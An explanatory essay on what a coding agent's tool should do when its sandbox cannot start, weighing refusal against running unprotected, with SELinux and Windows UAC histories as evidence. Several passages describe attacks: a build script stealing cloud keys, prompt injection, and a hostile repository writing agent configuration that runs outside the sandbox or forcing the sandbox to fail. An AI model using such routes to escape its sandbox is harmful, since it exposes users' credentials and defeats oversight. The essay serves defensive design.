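# When an agent's sandbox cannot start: refusing to run, running unprotected, and why users switch protections off

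## What an agent can do when its sandbox cannot start

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a person's computer. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands to install packages, build programs and run tests. These commands run under the user's account, so by default they can access whatever the user can. Many agents therefore run them in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and network addresses they can access.

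A sandbox needs certain packages, kernel features or permissions to start, and a given machine may lack one of them. The tool's designers must decide whether it should then refuse to run the command, which stops the user's work, or run it without the protection the user expected. The classic advice in computer security is to refuse. But a user who cannot work may turn the sandbox off, and may leave it off long after the original fault is fixed.

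### One command, with and without a sandbox

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's repository and asks an agent to get its tests running. The agent runs `make test`. A line in the build instructions opens `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's cloud tools keep the user's access keys, and sends the contents to a server. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the process runs as the user who owns the file. An attacker could get the same result by prompt injection, which is planting text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. That isn't necessary here, because the malicious line is in code that any developer might have run by hand.

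An approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user before it runs a command, offers limited protection. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert gives the example of `npm install`, a routine command that fetches a project's dependencies. The user approves the command on the screen, but the harm comes from a later step that the command sets off. A sandbox covers the later steps too, because every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, distinguishes in its documentation between permission settings, which determine whether a command runs, and isolation, which restricts what the command can reach once it is running.

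The sandbox can stop this theft by hiding the credentials file or by blocking the connection to the attacker's server, but not every policy does both. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code limits where commands may write and asks before a command contacts a new network domain, but the user configures any limits on reading, according to Arrange Act Assert. Without such limits, the build script can read the keys, and only the network rule keeps them on the machine.

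### What the sandbox is made of, and what can be missing

Most Linux agent sandboxes start from a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary user build an isolated environment. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have full privileges inside such a namespace and none outside it, and ordinary users have been able to create them since Linux 3.8. Bubblewrap, or bwrap, builds sandboxes out of namespaces and needs a user namespace unless root runs it. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, it creates an empty file system, invisible from the host, and the caller adds only the directories the command should have. Container tools such as Docker can also isolate a command, but Bubblewrap's developers warn in their README that an ordinary user with access to such a tool can easily use it to get a root shell on the host.

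Two further Linux features let a process restrict itself. Landlock lets it limit its own file access and, on newer kernels, its network access. Seccomp lets it filter its own system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Seccomp alone is not enough for an agent. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The corresponding system on a Mac is Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, so users have nothing to install.

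On other machines several things can be absent:

- A package. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and also socat, a program that relays network connections.
- A recent enough kernel, with the right options. Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13, and it works only if whoever built the kernel included it and the machine enables it at boot.
- A permission. The kernel may support user namespaces while local policy withholds them, as when Ubuntu uses the security module AppArmor to limit which programs may create them.
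- A supported platform. Bubblewrap does not run on native Windows. It does not run on WSL1 either, the first version of Microsoft's layer for Linux programs, because, as Anthropic explains, WSL1 lacks the kernel features it requires.
- Room to nest. Developers often put an agent in a container, and an unprivileged container may not let bubblewrap build a second sandbox inside the first.

Some of these gaps take much longer to close than others. A developer with administrator rights can install a package in a minute, but one on a shared server may wait weeks for a new kernel. On an unsupported platform, there is no fix to wait for.

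### The five responses

Go back to `make test` on a machine where the sandbox will not start. A tool has five responses open to it.

1. It can refuse. The tests do not run, the keys stay where they are, and the user gets an error message, ideally one that names the missing piece. Engineers call this failing closed: when the protection cannot work, the protected action does not happen.
2. It can ask a person. The user sees a prompt with the words `make test`, which is exactly what they wanted the agent to run. Most people would presumably say yes, and then the script takes the keys.
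3. It can use a weaker sandbox. Whether this saves the keys depends on which restriction has gone. The early versions of Landlock could restrict files but not network connections. If the policy hides the credentials file, such a fallback still works. If the policy leaves the file readable and relies on the network rule, the keys leave the machine just as they would with no sandbox at all.
4. It can warn and run. The script takes the keys, and a line in the terminal records that the sandbox was unavailable. This is failing open: the action goes ahead without the protection.
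5. It can run silently. The script takes the keys and the user goes on believing that a sandbox is in place.

A sandbox often lets the user run commands without approving each one, which is part of its appeal. If the sandbox cannot start and the tool silently continues without it, with approval prompts still off, the user loses both protections without knowing it.

The tools for building sandboxes have opposite defaults when setup fails. Bubblewrap exits with an error. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's guide for programmers, recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports, because its developer cannot know which kernel it will run on. On a machine without Landlock, the guide's sample code prints an error message and keeps running.

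Both defaults make sense for the programs they were designed for. A document viewer that uses Landlock to contain its own bugs is no less safe on an old kernel than it was before Landlock existed, and refusing to open documents would gain its users very little. An agent that runs strangers' build scripts is different, because the sandbox is part of the reason the user allows it to run them. Bubblewrap's developers made nearly the same distinction with an option called `--not-a-security-boundary`. It is for callers such as the games platform Steam, which use bwrap to rearrange a program's view of the file system and do not depend on it for safety. With this option, bwrap warns about certain setup failures and continues, but it still stops if it cannot create the namespaces at all.

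### A sandbox that will not start, and a sandbox that blocks too much

A sandbox that cannot start is different from one that works but blocks a legitimate command, though people often confuse the two. For example, a test suite may fail in a working sandbox because it needs to write to a cache in the home directory or download a file from a server that the policy does not list. Many tools then run the failed command again outside the sandbox, which is called an unsandboxed retry. According to makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission settings to the retry, so commands that the user has already allowed run without a prompt and the rest bring one up.

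A sandbox that blocks one command and a sandbox that cannot start can look much the same to the user. In both cases, a command that should work fails with an error like "Operation not permitted". When a working sandbox blocks a command, the user can add one directory or domain to the policy and keep everything else. But when the sandbox cannot start, there is no policy to adjust, and every command on the machine has the same problem until someone supplies the missing prerequisite.

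Mistaking a single blocked command for a sandbox that cannot start, or the reverse, leaves commands unprotected. A user who switches the sandbox off because one command was blocked loses protection for every other command too. A tool that treats a failed start as an ordinary blocked command will retry every command outside the sandbox, so it fails open although nobody designed it to.

### Two principles from 1975

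*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic case for refusal. One of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it grants access.

Their argument for this is based on how people find mistakes. A mechanism that grants explicit permissions tends to fail by refusing someone who should have had access, and that person complains, so the fault is "quickly detected". If the mechanism instead lists what to forbid, it tends to fail by allowing something it should have stopped, which may never be noticed in normal use. Strictly speaking, the principle concerns the decisions of a running mechanism, and a sandbox that never started makes none. But the reasoning still applies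 fairly well, and another of the eight principles, complete mediation, supports applying it here. That principle requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly include initialization and recovery along with normal operation.

The last principle on their list is psychological acceptability, which means that the interface should be easy enough to use that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly".

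When a sandbox cannot start, these two principles conflict. Refusing to run satisfies the first. But the person who detects the fault so quickly is a developer in the middle of a task, who may not know what a user namespace is or have permission to change the kernel's settings. The developer usually does have an override, meaning a setting, flag or button that gets a user past a protection. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument assumes, without discussing it, that whoever notices the refusal will repair its cause. On a time-sharing computer in 1975, an ordinary user could do little except report the problem to the people who ran the machine. On a laptop, the same person is user and administrator, and the quickest way to get rid of the error may be to turn off the sandbox.

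Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles are not absolute rules but "serve best as warnings", and that a design which violates one deserves a careful review to see whether the trouble is real. On that reading, a tool may fail open if its designers can explain why this is tolerable in the particular case. Running unprotected without telling the user is harder to justify, because the concern behind fail-safe defaults is failure that nobody notices.

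### Why a sensible user might switch the sandbox off

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' reasons largely concerned the burdens and benefits of compliance for them personally. Beautement and colleagues describe the limited effort people will put up with for security as a budget, and found that compliance falls once that limit is passed. Employers can change the limit and use the budget where compliance matters most. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, again centres on a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

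These interviews were with office staff about company rules, and they don't measure how often blocked developers turn to an override. They do suggest why refusing to run asks a lot of a user. Each prompt takes a few seconds, but a refusal may require an hour of system administration before the user can do any work, just when they want to get something else done.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further and argued that users who ignore security advice are often right to. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley compares the effort that advice demands of everybody with the harm it spares the few who become victims. Let *p* be the share of users whom an attack harms in a year and *H* the harm to each. Advice that lowers *p* by Δ*p* is worth following only if

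cost per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

The threshold is often tiny. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, then advice that takes each user more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly. Herley's real-life example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. Doing so for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, while the expected loss from phishing is 2.22 minutes a year.

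The same calculation applies to a missing prerequisite. Suppose, using invented figures, that the repair would take a developer two hours and cleaning up after stolen keys would take 20. The repair is worth the time only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than ten percentage points. A developer could reasonably doubt that it does, because when a package is missing, the command that the tool has just refused to run is almost always harmless, so the refusal looks like a false alarm to the user.

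But stolen cloud keys also hurt the developer's employer, and perhaps its customers. If the total harm is equivalent to 2,000 hours, the same two-hour repair is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least a tenth of a percentage point. In Herley's banking examples, the banks bore most of the direct loss, so what was best for the user already differed from what was best for everyone. The difference is probably larger for a developer whose keys give access to a company's systems. Herley also stresses that little was known about the true rates of most attacks, and that the paper does not encourage people to ignore security policies. It does give a reason to expect overrides from people who understand their own interests well, and better warnings alone will not change that.

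### An exposure model

A small model shows how much hangs on this. It is illustrative: none of the numbers below is a measurement.

Suppose that *N* machines, each with one user, cannot start the sandbox for *F* days. If the tool runs anyway, the result is *N* × *F* machine-days of exposure. If the tool refuses to run, a share *s* of the users switch the sandbox off for *D* days, which results in *N* × *s* × *D* machine-days of exposure. The rest wait for the repair and lose *N* × (1 − *s*) × *F* machine-days of work with the agent. With 100 machines, a 10-day fault, and 30% of users switching the sandbox off for 100 days, running anyway results in 1,000 machine-days of exposure, while refusing results in 3,000 machine-days of exposure and 700 of lost work.

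| Response | Machine-days exposed | Machine-days of agent work lost |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Warn and run; repair after 10 days | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refuse; 30 users switch the sandbox off for 100 days | 3,000 | 700 |
| Refuse; the override ends when the fault does | 300 | 700 |
| Run silently; nobody notices for 100 days | 10,000 | 0 |

With a lasting override, refusing to run triples the exposure compared with running unprotected, and it also leaves 70 people without their agent for ten days. Refusing reduces exposure only when *s* × *D* is smaller than *F*. With these values of *F* and *D*, that requires fewer than one user in ten to switch the sandbox off.

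The length of the override matters as much as the number of people who use it. If the tool restores the sandbox as soon as the fault is gone, the same 30 users produce only 300 exposed machine-days. Compared with warning and running, refusing to run then loses exactly one machine-day of work for each machine-day of exposure it prevents. Refusal is worth it if the expected harm of an unprotected day is greater than the benefit of a day with the agent. That may well be false for someone who works only on their own code, but it is more plausible for someone who opens strangers' repositories all day.

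The first row is favorable to running with a warning, because it assumes that somebody reads the message and repairs the fault within ten days. If people scroll past it, *F* grows, and after 30 days running with a warning has exposed as many machine-days as refusal with the lasting override. When the failure is silent, nothing prompts anyone to look. Refusal should get the fault repaired sooner, as Saltzer and Schroeder would predict. If complaints bring a repair on day two, the lost work falls from 700 machine-days to 140, and exposure under the expiring override falls from 300 to 60. Exposure under the lasting override remains 3,000, because the users who switched the sandbox off have no reason to notice that it would now start.

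The model also treats every exposed day as equal, though the risk varies. A day with approval prompts or a weaker sandbox should count for less than a full day of exposure, but nobody knows how much less. A user who gives up on the sandbox may go straight to full-access mode, where the agent runs commands without a sandbox or approval prompts, and that day should count for more.

The model assumes that the fault is an accident, though this assumption doesn't appear in its formulas. It is the assumption I would trust least if the model were used to guide a real design.

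A hostile repository might cause the sandbox to fail. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session that can write to the agent's configuration files can leave instructions there that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. If an attacker can also make the sandbox fail, a tool that runs anyway lets the attacker choose when the machine is exposed. A package that was never installed is little reason to suspect an attack, but it is more suspicious when a sandbox that worked yesterday fails just after the agent has opened a stranger's code. A tool could reasonably refuse to run in the second case even if it only warns in the first.

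## SELinux: administrators who turned enforcement off

The exposure a refusal causes depends on how many blocked users switch the protection off, and for how long. For more than twenty years, Linux administrators have had to decide whether to switch off SELinux, an access-control system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) originally developed. SELinux usually starts without trouble, but administrators complain that it blocks legitimate tasks, so its history mostly shows how people treat a protection that interferes with their work.

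### One denial, three modes

Under ordinary Unix permissions, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Mandatory access control adds a system-wide policy that every process must obey, even one running as root. SELinux labels each process and resource, and the kernel denies any action the policy does not explicitly allow. A process's label is called its domain.

Suppose a company's website has a contact form that sends an email. The web server runs in the domain `httpd_t`, and no SELinux rule allows that domain to connect to the mail port. When the server tries to connect, the kernel blocks it and logs the label of the process, the label of the port and the forbidden action. The form stops working, and the administrator checks the ordinary permissions but finds nothing wrong. The administrator then types `setenforce 0`, and the form works.

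That command also lifts SELinux's restrictions from every other program on the server. A much smaller fix is to turn on one of the policy's on/off switches, called booleans, that lets the web server send mail. The example comes from a discussion among users of CentOS, a free rebuild of Red Hat's commercial Linux. Mikesell (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, objected that the Apache web server could not send mail by default, and another administrator pointed to the boolean. But an administrator has to know that the boolean exists, while `setenforce 0` gets past any denial, so it requires no diagnosis.

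SELinux has three modes. In enforcing mode it blocks and logs forbidden actions, and in permissive mode it only logs them. When it is disabled, the kernel does not consult it at all. The Fedora Project's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020) points out that `setenforce 0` switches SELinux to permissive mode, although people often say that the command disables it.

Enforcement is easier to restore from permissive mode than after SELinux has been disabled. An administrator in permissive mode can read the log to see what enforcement would break, then return to enforcing with one command. Permissive mode set with `setenforce 0` also ends at the next restart, unless the configuration file sets it too. While SELinux is disabled, new files get no labels, so the number of unlabeled files grows the longer it stays off. The administrator must then relabel the file system before enforcement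 will work properly again.

### Fedora's retreat from the strict policy

Fedora, the community Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, first tried SELinux in 2004, with a strict NSA policy covering the whole system. Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, recalls that the developers found hundreds of problems in the policy, and that users who had customized their machines in unexpected ways ran into conflicts. That spring, the third test release of Fedora Core 2 shipped with SELinux off by default, according to the announcement Daniels (2004) quotes in *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*.

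The developers then wrote a "targeted" policy. It confined a few network services, such as the web server and the name server, and left most other processes in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where only ordinary Unix permissions applied. An administrator could also exempt Apache alone and keep the other services confined. Fedora Core 3 enabled this policy by default. According to *SElinux* (Sundaram, 2006), the policy covered about a dozen services in that release and 91 in the next.

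The retreat made SELinux tolerable, but it did not turn SELinux back on for people who had already disabled it. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported from conversations at Red Hat that a high percentage of Fedora developers had disabled SELinux during the strict-policy test. That setting would survive an upgrade, so the new policy would not run on their machines unless they re-enabled SELinux by hand, which Walters asked them to do. This is an example of the exposure model's lasting override, because the setting remained after the fault was fixed.

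Developers who leave SELinux off can also cause problems for users who keep it on. In 2010, a Fedora developer remarked that "Nobody I know enables SELinux". Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, answered that maintainers who do not test their packages in enforcing mode give a broken experience to everyone who kept the default. Those users then have a reason to turn SELinux off too.

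Later tools tried to make denials easier to understand. The program sealert turns log entries into explanations with a suggested fix, and a graphical tool in version 6 of Red Hat's commercial system lists the booleans. m.roth (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, complained that for some denials sealert recommended switching on a boolean that was already on and had nothing to do with the problem. The developer who knew nobody with SELinux enabled also blamed "hundreds of errors" in the desktop alert program. Gaudreault (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, suspected a labeling fault that two commands would repair, a fix the alerts had apparently not led the developer to.

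### How many machines ran with it off

The best numbers come from Smolt, a voluntary census of Fedora users' machines. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux enabled on only 46.7% of 347,347 machines, and one user concluded that more people disliked SELinux than liked it. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, pointed out that Smolt had collected this information only since Fedora 8, so older machines, which had reported nothing, lowered the figure. A query for Fedora 8 alone put the share at 94%, though Morris was not sure what the numbers meant. "Enabled" also included permissive mode, in which SELinux blocks nothing.

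By December 2008 the census also reported SELinux modes. *SElinux on upgraded machines* (Anderson, 2008) reproduces the results for about 175,000 machines. SELinux was enabled on 85.5% of them and enforcing on 75.7%. It was disabled on 9.9%, permissive on 3.1%, and not installed on 3.1%. The remaining 8.2% were listed as "targeted", which is a policy, not a mode. So between 76% and 84% of these machines were enforcing, and at least 13% had SELinux disabled or permissive.

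That 13% is a share of all machines, including those whose owners were never blocked. The exposure model requires the share of blocked users who switch protection off, which was presumably higher. In July 2010 SELinux was enabled on 68.9% of machines, but Gaudreault noted that the census listed 18.7% as "Unknown". Excluding those machines, the share was about 85%, much the same as in 2008.

All these figures describe Fedora users who chose to take part, and Fedora retired Smolt in 2012. Business servers may have been quite different. Walsh, who worked on SELinux at Red Hat, said in talks in 2010 that the "disable rate" was high on Red Hat Enterprise Linux but not on Fedora, according to the Fedora Project's *Marketing SeLinux*, which gives no numbers. When a CentOS user asked in 2012 for statistics from production environments, people replied with experience and opinion. Mikesell also asked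 how much of administrators' time SELinux took on average, and whether anyone had measured it. One administrator thought it took no more than a proper firewall, while m.roth estimated "A *lot* of time." There still seems to be no good figure for production servers.

Counting machines with SELinux disabled would overstate how many users turned it off, because some never made that choice. Ctrl.blog describes two hosting companies that rented out Fedora servers without working SELinux. Vultr had switched it off in the configuration. Linode had left it on but supplied a kernel built without SELinux support, so its servers printed odd messages at startup and ran with no policy in force. This is equivalent to an agent running with only a warning when its sandbox lacks a kernel feature. Someone who rented a Linode server and checked only the configuration file would have believed that SELinux was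 protecting it.

### An experiment with three confinement systems

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested whether people could write working restrictions for a program. They compared SELinux with AppArmor, which lists the files each program may use, and with their own system, FBAC-LSM. In FBAC-LSM, the user says what kind of program it is, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the software generates most of the detailed rules.

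The 39 participants were mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Each used all three systems in random order, with training videos and about an hour per system. They had to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had modified to behave like a Trojan horse. The researchers then checked every virtual machine to see whether the restrictions were in force and whether the programs still worked.

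| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Mean usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Opera policy in force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Opera policy in force, and Opera runs | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Opera policy written but not in force | 3 of 31 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 39 |

Only about one in ten SELinux attempts produced a browser that was both confined and usable. The rate would be lower if the count included eight SELinux machines that would no longer start, seven of them apparently because of rules the participants had written.

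The last row of the table is the most relevant to a failed sandbox. These participants had written a policy but, Schreuders and colleagues suspect, often did not know that it was not being enforced. SELinux's tool created new policies in permissive mode, and some participants forgot to edit a file by hand afterwards to enforce them. Leaving AppArmor's setup wizard in the ordinary way could also leave a policy unenforced. FBAC-LSM enforced policies by default and showed their status in its main window, and nobody left one inactive by mistake. The researchers missed a similar failure during setup and the pilot study because the error message was so obscure. An existing SELinux policy for the game conflicted with any new one, which spoiled the game task for 22 participants.

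Asking people to review rules also worked badly. AppArmor recorded what a program did, then prompted the user to allow or deny each action. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. On 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines, including those with no policy in force, the fake game could still read the file of hashed passwords.

Schreuders and colleagues had designed the winning system, though they did not tell the participants. Writing a new policy is also much harder than using one that the distribution supplies, which is all most administrators had to do. Schreuders and colleagues remark that users will probably disable a mechanism that stops their programs from working, but the experiment did not measure how often people do this, and no participant had the chance to do it over weeks of real use.

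### Android, where the user has no switch

Android phones also run SELinux, though few of their owners have heard of it. According to the Android Open Source Project, Google's developers introduced it in stages. Android 4.3 ran it in permissive mode, version 4.4 enforced it for a few crucial system processes, and version 5.0 enforced it for everything, more than 60 domains in all. The compatibility rules in the project's *9.7. Security Features* require manufacturers to ship devices with every domain in enforcing mode.

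On a phone, the people who write the policy also deal with its failures. The shared core policy makes up about 90–95% of the rules on a device, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy*, and the manufacturer writes the rest. Engineers can switch a development build to permissive mode, see what enforcement would have blocked, and correct the rules before the phone goes on sale. The guidance tells manufacturers not to let owners customize the policy or "Scare users with policy violations", and to prefer rules that are too broad to rules that break the device. A looser policy is therefore one drawback of giving owners no way to turn enforcement off.

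Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusal works well here, because whoever notices a fault during testing can also repair it. A manufacturer can test because it knows the hardware and system software in advance, but the maker of a coding agent doesn't know the user's kernel or what the user will build. It could still introduce the sandbox requirement in stages, first recording how often the sandbox would have failed to start and only later making that failure block anything.

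### Overrides that cover less

A permissive domain is an override for one program. SELinux logs what that program does without blocking it and continues to enforce the policy on everything else. For the administrator with the broken contact form, the choices are:

| Override | What it lifts | When it ends |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The mail boolean | The ban on the web server sending mail | When someone turns it off |
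| A permissive domain | All SELinux limits on the web server | When someone removes it |
| `setenforce 0` | All SELinux limits on the machine | At the next restart |
| Permissive mode in the configuration file | All SELinux limits on the machine | When someone edits the file |
| `selinux=0` at startup | All limits, logging and labeling | When someone removes it, restarts and relabels |

Making a domain permissive takes almost as little diagnosis as running `setenforce 0`, since the administrator only has to know which program is failing. But it leaves that program unprotected, and the program may be the one that most needs protection, such as a web server open to the internet. Android's developers make a new domain permissive temporarily, while they study the log and refine the rules. Android's compatibility rules ban permissive domains on finished devices.

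The kernel's developers have removed one override. It let administrators disable SELinux through its configuration file during startup, before the kernel loaded a policy. To allow this, the kernel had to keep its security hooks, the points at which it calls SELinux and similar modules, writable after startup. This gave an attacker who could write to kernel memory a better chance of switching the checks off, even on machines whose administrators never used the override, as long as their kernel included the option.

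Fedora's developers proposed, for Fedora 34, dropping support for disabling SELinux at runtime, and Moore (2023), in *selinux*, removed it from the kernel. Before the removal, using it triggered a warning and a 15-second delay. Moore knew of only one report of visible breakage in several years. Administrators may still have been disabling SELinux, though, because the `selinux=0` boot parameter still works. The old line in the configuration file also still works in practice, because it now leaves SELinux in the kernel without a policy, where it checks nothing.

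### Good reasons to turn it off

Some administrators had sound reasons for turning enforcement off. Peltier (2012), who managed research computing at Simon Fraser University, reported in *selinux on/off percentage* keeping SELinux enforcing on almost all servers. The exceptions were one or perhaps two machines with old code that "would take months to figure out", and the desktops, where research work made SELinux very hard to manage. By Herley's test, months of work on one server would be worthwhile only if it prevented a very large expected loss. Smalley (2006), writing from the NSA in *SElinux*, called disabling SELinux "a legitimate option for users" and wanted developers to make SELinux easier to use instead of blaming those who turned it off.

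Peltier's servers show that an exception can stay small, since one difficult program did not lead to a general decision against SELinux. A permissive domain might have narrowed the exception from a whole server to that one program. The desktops are harder to handle with an exception, because researchers keep running new software and there is no single program to exempt. The desktops are also the closest match to a developer's laptop.

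Desktop users who turned SELinux off lost relatively little protection, because the targeted policy mainly covered network services and left ordinary login sessions unrestricted. Even with SELinux enforcing, a malicious `make test` run from a terminal could have read the user's cloud keys. An agent's sandbox is meant to confine such commands, so a developer who turns it off for the same understandable reasons loses much more protection.

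## User Account Control: fewer prompts to stop users disabling them

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007, prompts the user for approval, whereas SELinux blocks a forbidden action without a prompt. UAC's protection can fail if users turn it off or if they leave it on and approve everything, and Microsoft published figures on both problems.

### What happens when a program asks for more rights

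On Windows XP, most people worked in an administrator account, so every program they ran could change the whole system. Many developers wrote programs that assumed they would have this access. Russinovich recalls in *User Account Control* that even looking at the time zone in XP's control panel required administrator rights.

*User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the Windows core, describes how Vista gives an administrator two security tokens at login. A token records what a program may do. One carries ordinary rights and the other carries full administrator rights. Programs start with the ordinary token. When a program needs more rights, as an installer usually does, Windows dims the screen and asks the user to allow or cancel the request. If the user allows it, only that program gets administrator rights. Someone with a standard account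 has to enter an administrator's password or other credentials instead.

The dimmed screen is a separate "secure desktop" that belongs to the system. Other programs can't draw on it, so malware can't fake the prompt or cover the real publisher's name with a trusted one.

DeVaan writes in *Update on UAC* that Vista users could have all the prompts or none. If they chose none, every program an administrator started ran with full rights. Russinovich explains that the lowest setting also disables a compatibility feature that redirects old programs' writes away from system areas, and Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, which makes it harder for malware that has infected the browser to change the user's settings. Because one switch controlled both the prompts and Protected Mode, users who only wanted to stop the prompts also got a weaker browser.

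UAC protects the system much more than the user's own files. Russinovich points out that malware with ordinary rights can still steal or delete all of a user's data. The malicious `make test` would therefore not have triggered a UAC prompt, and SELinux's targeted policy would not have stopped it either.

### How many people kept it on

In March 2008, *Maximum PC* magazine wrote that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". Microsoft responded in *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) with data from 9 million user sessions between October and December 2007. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

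The figure changed slightly as it was repeated. In April, David Cross, a Microsoft product manager who had worked on UAC, spoke at the RSA security conference, and CRN's *Microsoft Exec* reported that 88% of all Vista *users* kept UAC on. If both figures come from the same data, "users" should be "sessions". A session lasts from login to logout, or a day at most, so daily users account for many more sessions each than weekend users. Fathi says some power users had disabled UAC. If they logged in more than average, the share of users who kept it on would be somewhat higher than 88%. The figure also leaves out offices.

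Still, the magazine was wrong about most users, since UAC was off in only 12% of sessions. That is close to the Fedora census's 13% for SELinux, but the UAC figure is more useful for the exposure model because nearly everyone must have seen a prompt. Half of all Vista sessions in the early months included one. The 12% is therefore a rough estimate of how many people switch off a protection that has interrupted them. The share is probably higher for an agent that refuses to run, which disrupts the user's work far more than a click does.

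### Annoying users to change software

"The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," Cross said, as quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft*. Microsoft wanted software makers to stop requiring administrator rights, and in Guru3D's *Microsoft* Cross says that "we needed a heavy hammer to do it". Irritated customers would presumably complain to the program's developer, who would fix it.

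Russinovich gives a milder version of the same plan. He describes the prompt as a convenience that kept people in an account with ordinary rights. If Microsoft had made them log in to a separate administrator account for each system change, most would have "switch[ed] once" and stayed there, and developers would have gone on writing software for administrator accounts.

Microsoft's data show large changes during Vista's first year and a half. The later figures in the table are from 2008, except the one in the first row, which is from the end of 2007.

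| Microsoft's figures for Vista | Earlier | Later |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Consumer sessions with UAC on | 84% | 88% |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent prompts | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs causing prompts fell by 78%. Software makers rewriting their programs probably explains much of this, though not necessarily all. Fathi notes that people install programs and change settings most often when a computer is new, so prompts become rarer as machines age. The count also treats an installer and the program it installs as separate items, so fewer installations would reduce it even if nobody rewrote anything.

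Microsoft was slower than other companies to fix its software. Windows caused about 40% of all prompts, and its share of the most frequent prompts rose as other companies fixed their programs. Russinovich concedes that the prompts did nothing to "educate or encourage" Microsoft's developers.

To keep pressure on developers to repair their programs, Microsoft refused to let users list programs that could skip the prompt. Many users had been asking for such a list since the Vista beta because a program they used every day prompted them each time. Russinovich sympathized but thought the risk was too high. Installers need administrator rights anyway, so a developer could have the installer add the program to the list instead of repairing it. UAC therefore had nothing like SELinux's permissive domain. A Vista user with one troublesome program could click through its prompts every day or turn off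 UAC for everything. To get programs repaired faster, Microsoft accepted that some users would turn it off.

That bargain depended on Microsoft's position, because companies that sold Windows software could hardly ignore complaints from Windows users. The maker of a coding agent has much less influence over the people who decide which kernel features its users' machines provide.

### Approving without reading

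Home users in Microsoft's data approved about 90% of prompts, and Fathi worried that people were answering from habit. The approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in a thousand came from malware (an invented figure), a user who read every prompt and judged perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them, nearly as many as a user who approved everything without looking. Fathi's figures also don't show whether home users refused the right prompts.

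A laboratory study that Fathi reports is better evidence. Only 13% of the participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7 that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file had come from. With these, 83% could explain the prompt. Better wording evidently helps people understand a prompt in a laboratory, where they have little else to do, but it may help less when they see many prompts during a working week.

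Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, of the University of British Columbia, observed and interviewed 45 users of Vista and Windows 7. All 45 worked in an administrator account, and 69% did not use UAC correctly. The 69% covers misuse in general, so it can't be compared with Microsoft's figure for sessions in which UAC was off. The researchers presented the study in 2010 at SOUPS, a conference on usable security, and it also forms part of Motiee's thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*.

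The interviews suggest a reason. About 91% of the participants did not know the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. Most of what they knew about limited accounts was what they couldn't do with them. Even if these users read a prompt carefully, they have little basis for refusing it, and approving it lets them get back to work.

A protection can therefore stay on and still protect very little. The exposure model would count a Vista machine with UAC on as protected even if its owner approved every prompt. Surveys of settings, like the Fedora census and Microsoft's 88% figure, also miss habitual approval. This habit is harder to fix than a forgotten override, since there is no setting to restore. Users of coding agents can also start approving prompts out of habit.

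SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, criticized the design of User Account Control during the Windows 7 beta. With the Unix command `sudo`, a person decides in advance to run something with more rights, whereas a User Account Control prompt appears when software requests those rights, leaving the user with "a judgment call to make". Coding agents work more like User Account Control, since the agent chooses the command and the user then judges it.

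Microsoft hoped that users would pay more attention to prompts if they saw fewer of them. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* sets out that reasoning and adds, "Or so the theory goes." Vista's figures don't confirm the theory, because the approval rate rose slightly as prompts became rarer, though the remaining prompts may also have deserved approval more often.

### The Windows 7 slider

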